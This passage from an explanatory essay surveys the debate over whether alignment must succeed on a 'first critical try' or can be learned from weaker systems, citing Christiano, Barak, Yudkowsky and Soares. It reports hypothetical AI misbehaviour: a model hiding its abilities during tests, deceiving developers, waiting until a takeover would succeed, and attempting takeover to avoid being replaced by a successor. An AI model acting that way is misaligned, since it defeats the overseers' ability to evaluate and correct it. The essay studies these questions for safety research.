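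Limiting what an AI can do still requires knowing its abilities. Carlsmith notes that developers who rely on a claim that their system can't do something are making a critical try on that claim. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can establish a lower limit on a system's abilities but not an upper one. A model that breaks into a test server can break into similar servers, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better instructions or tools.

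### Replies from those who trust graded tests

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepts that alignment has to be right on the first critical try, but thinks developers can learn a lot about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He argues that researchers can already study small models of alignment failures, and can study deception by an AI before it becomes dangerous. He expects developers to keep training their systems as abilities grow gradually, rather than in one big leap from safe to dangerous. He also doubts that an AI would conceal its abilities for long, because training rewards impressive results and so selects against systems that hold back.

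Christiano doesn't think the situation is safe, however. Developers can build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures won't force them to solve it in time. He thinks this is a much bigger problem for institutions than for science.

In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak similarly argues that there is no distinct "before" and "after", because AI abilities have grown continuously. A commenter on his post who takes the same side expects AIs to fail visibly many times, on a growing scale, before any could take over. If things still go badly, the commenter writes, people will have "had many shots and missed them all".

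Another participant answers that even on a gradual path, failures at some point stop being survivable, and lessons learned before that point must still apply after it. An AI able to plan a takeover also has a good reason to wait until it would succeed. The other side replies that a tendency to deceive would not appear suddenly, and that developers would see it grow from one version to the next. Some sceptics of this reply accept one exception, in which an AI attempts a takeover despite a small chance of success because it expects a more powerful successor to replace it.

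### What the dispute turns on

The first 50 emails are evidence about the other 1,150 because the agent drew them at random from the same list. Weaker AI systems aren't a random sample of stronger ones, so their good behaviour is evidence about stronger systems only if weaker and stronger systems are alike in the respects that matter. The two sides disagree about whether they are alike in those respects.

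A participant in the same discussion compares AI to a machine built in America, which usually still works in Australia because the differences in conditions don't affect it. Yudkowsky and Soares instead compare AI to Newton's mechanics, which passed an enormous number of tests but fails at speeds close to that of light. The warning signs were small anomalies, such as a slight irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Both kinds of case occur, and the comparisons don't show which one AI resembles.

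*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a failed takeover attempt by a weak AI would provide some useful information, but not experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. A reply on the same page suggests that the real disagreement is whether gradual progress gives people more than one chance. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists what will happen before the first superhuman system among the questions the book leaves open.

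Graded tests work much as Christiano and Barak expect if harmful tendencies show up in weaker systems and developers notice and correct them. The hacking incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI are mixed evidence on whether this happens. People survived these failures and learned from them, and Anthropic replayed its own in detail. But nobody noticed Anthropic's first incident for about six months, and none of the incidents was an attempt to seize power.

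*All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* argues that every technical plan works on a stand-in for the real problem, either a weaker system or a theory, and that its developers then have to hope the solution carries over. It recommends taking smaller steps, so that developers can test each new system in a limited and survivable way before they build the next. It also warns that this would require much less competition between developers, and that the only truly safe option is not to build superintelligent AI.

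Smaller steps would not necessarily settle the argument. *The limits of black box evaluations* describes the AI companies' reasoning as a hope that studying weaker systems will bring everyone to agreement, and doubts that tests can do so without advances in theory. Christiano's side would see a clean test result as evidence that the methods are working, while Yudkowsky's side would expect the same result from a dangerous system that had no real opportunity to cause harm.
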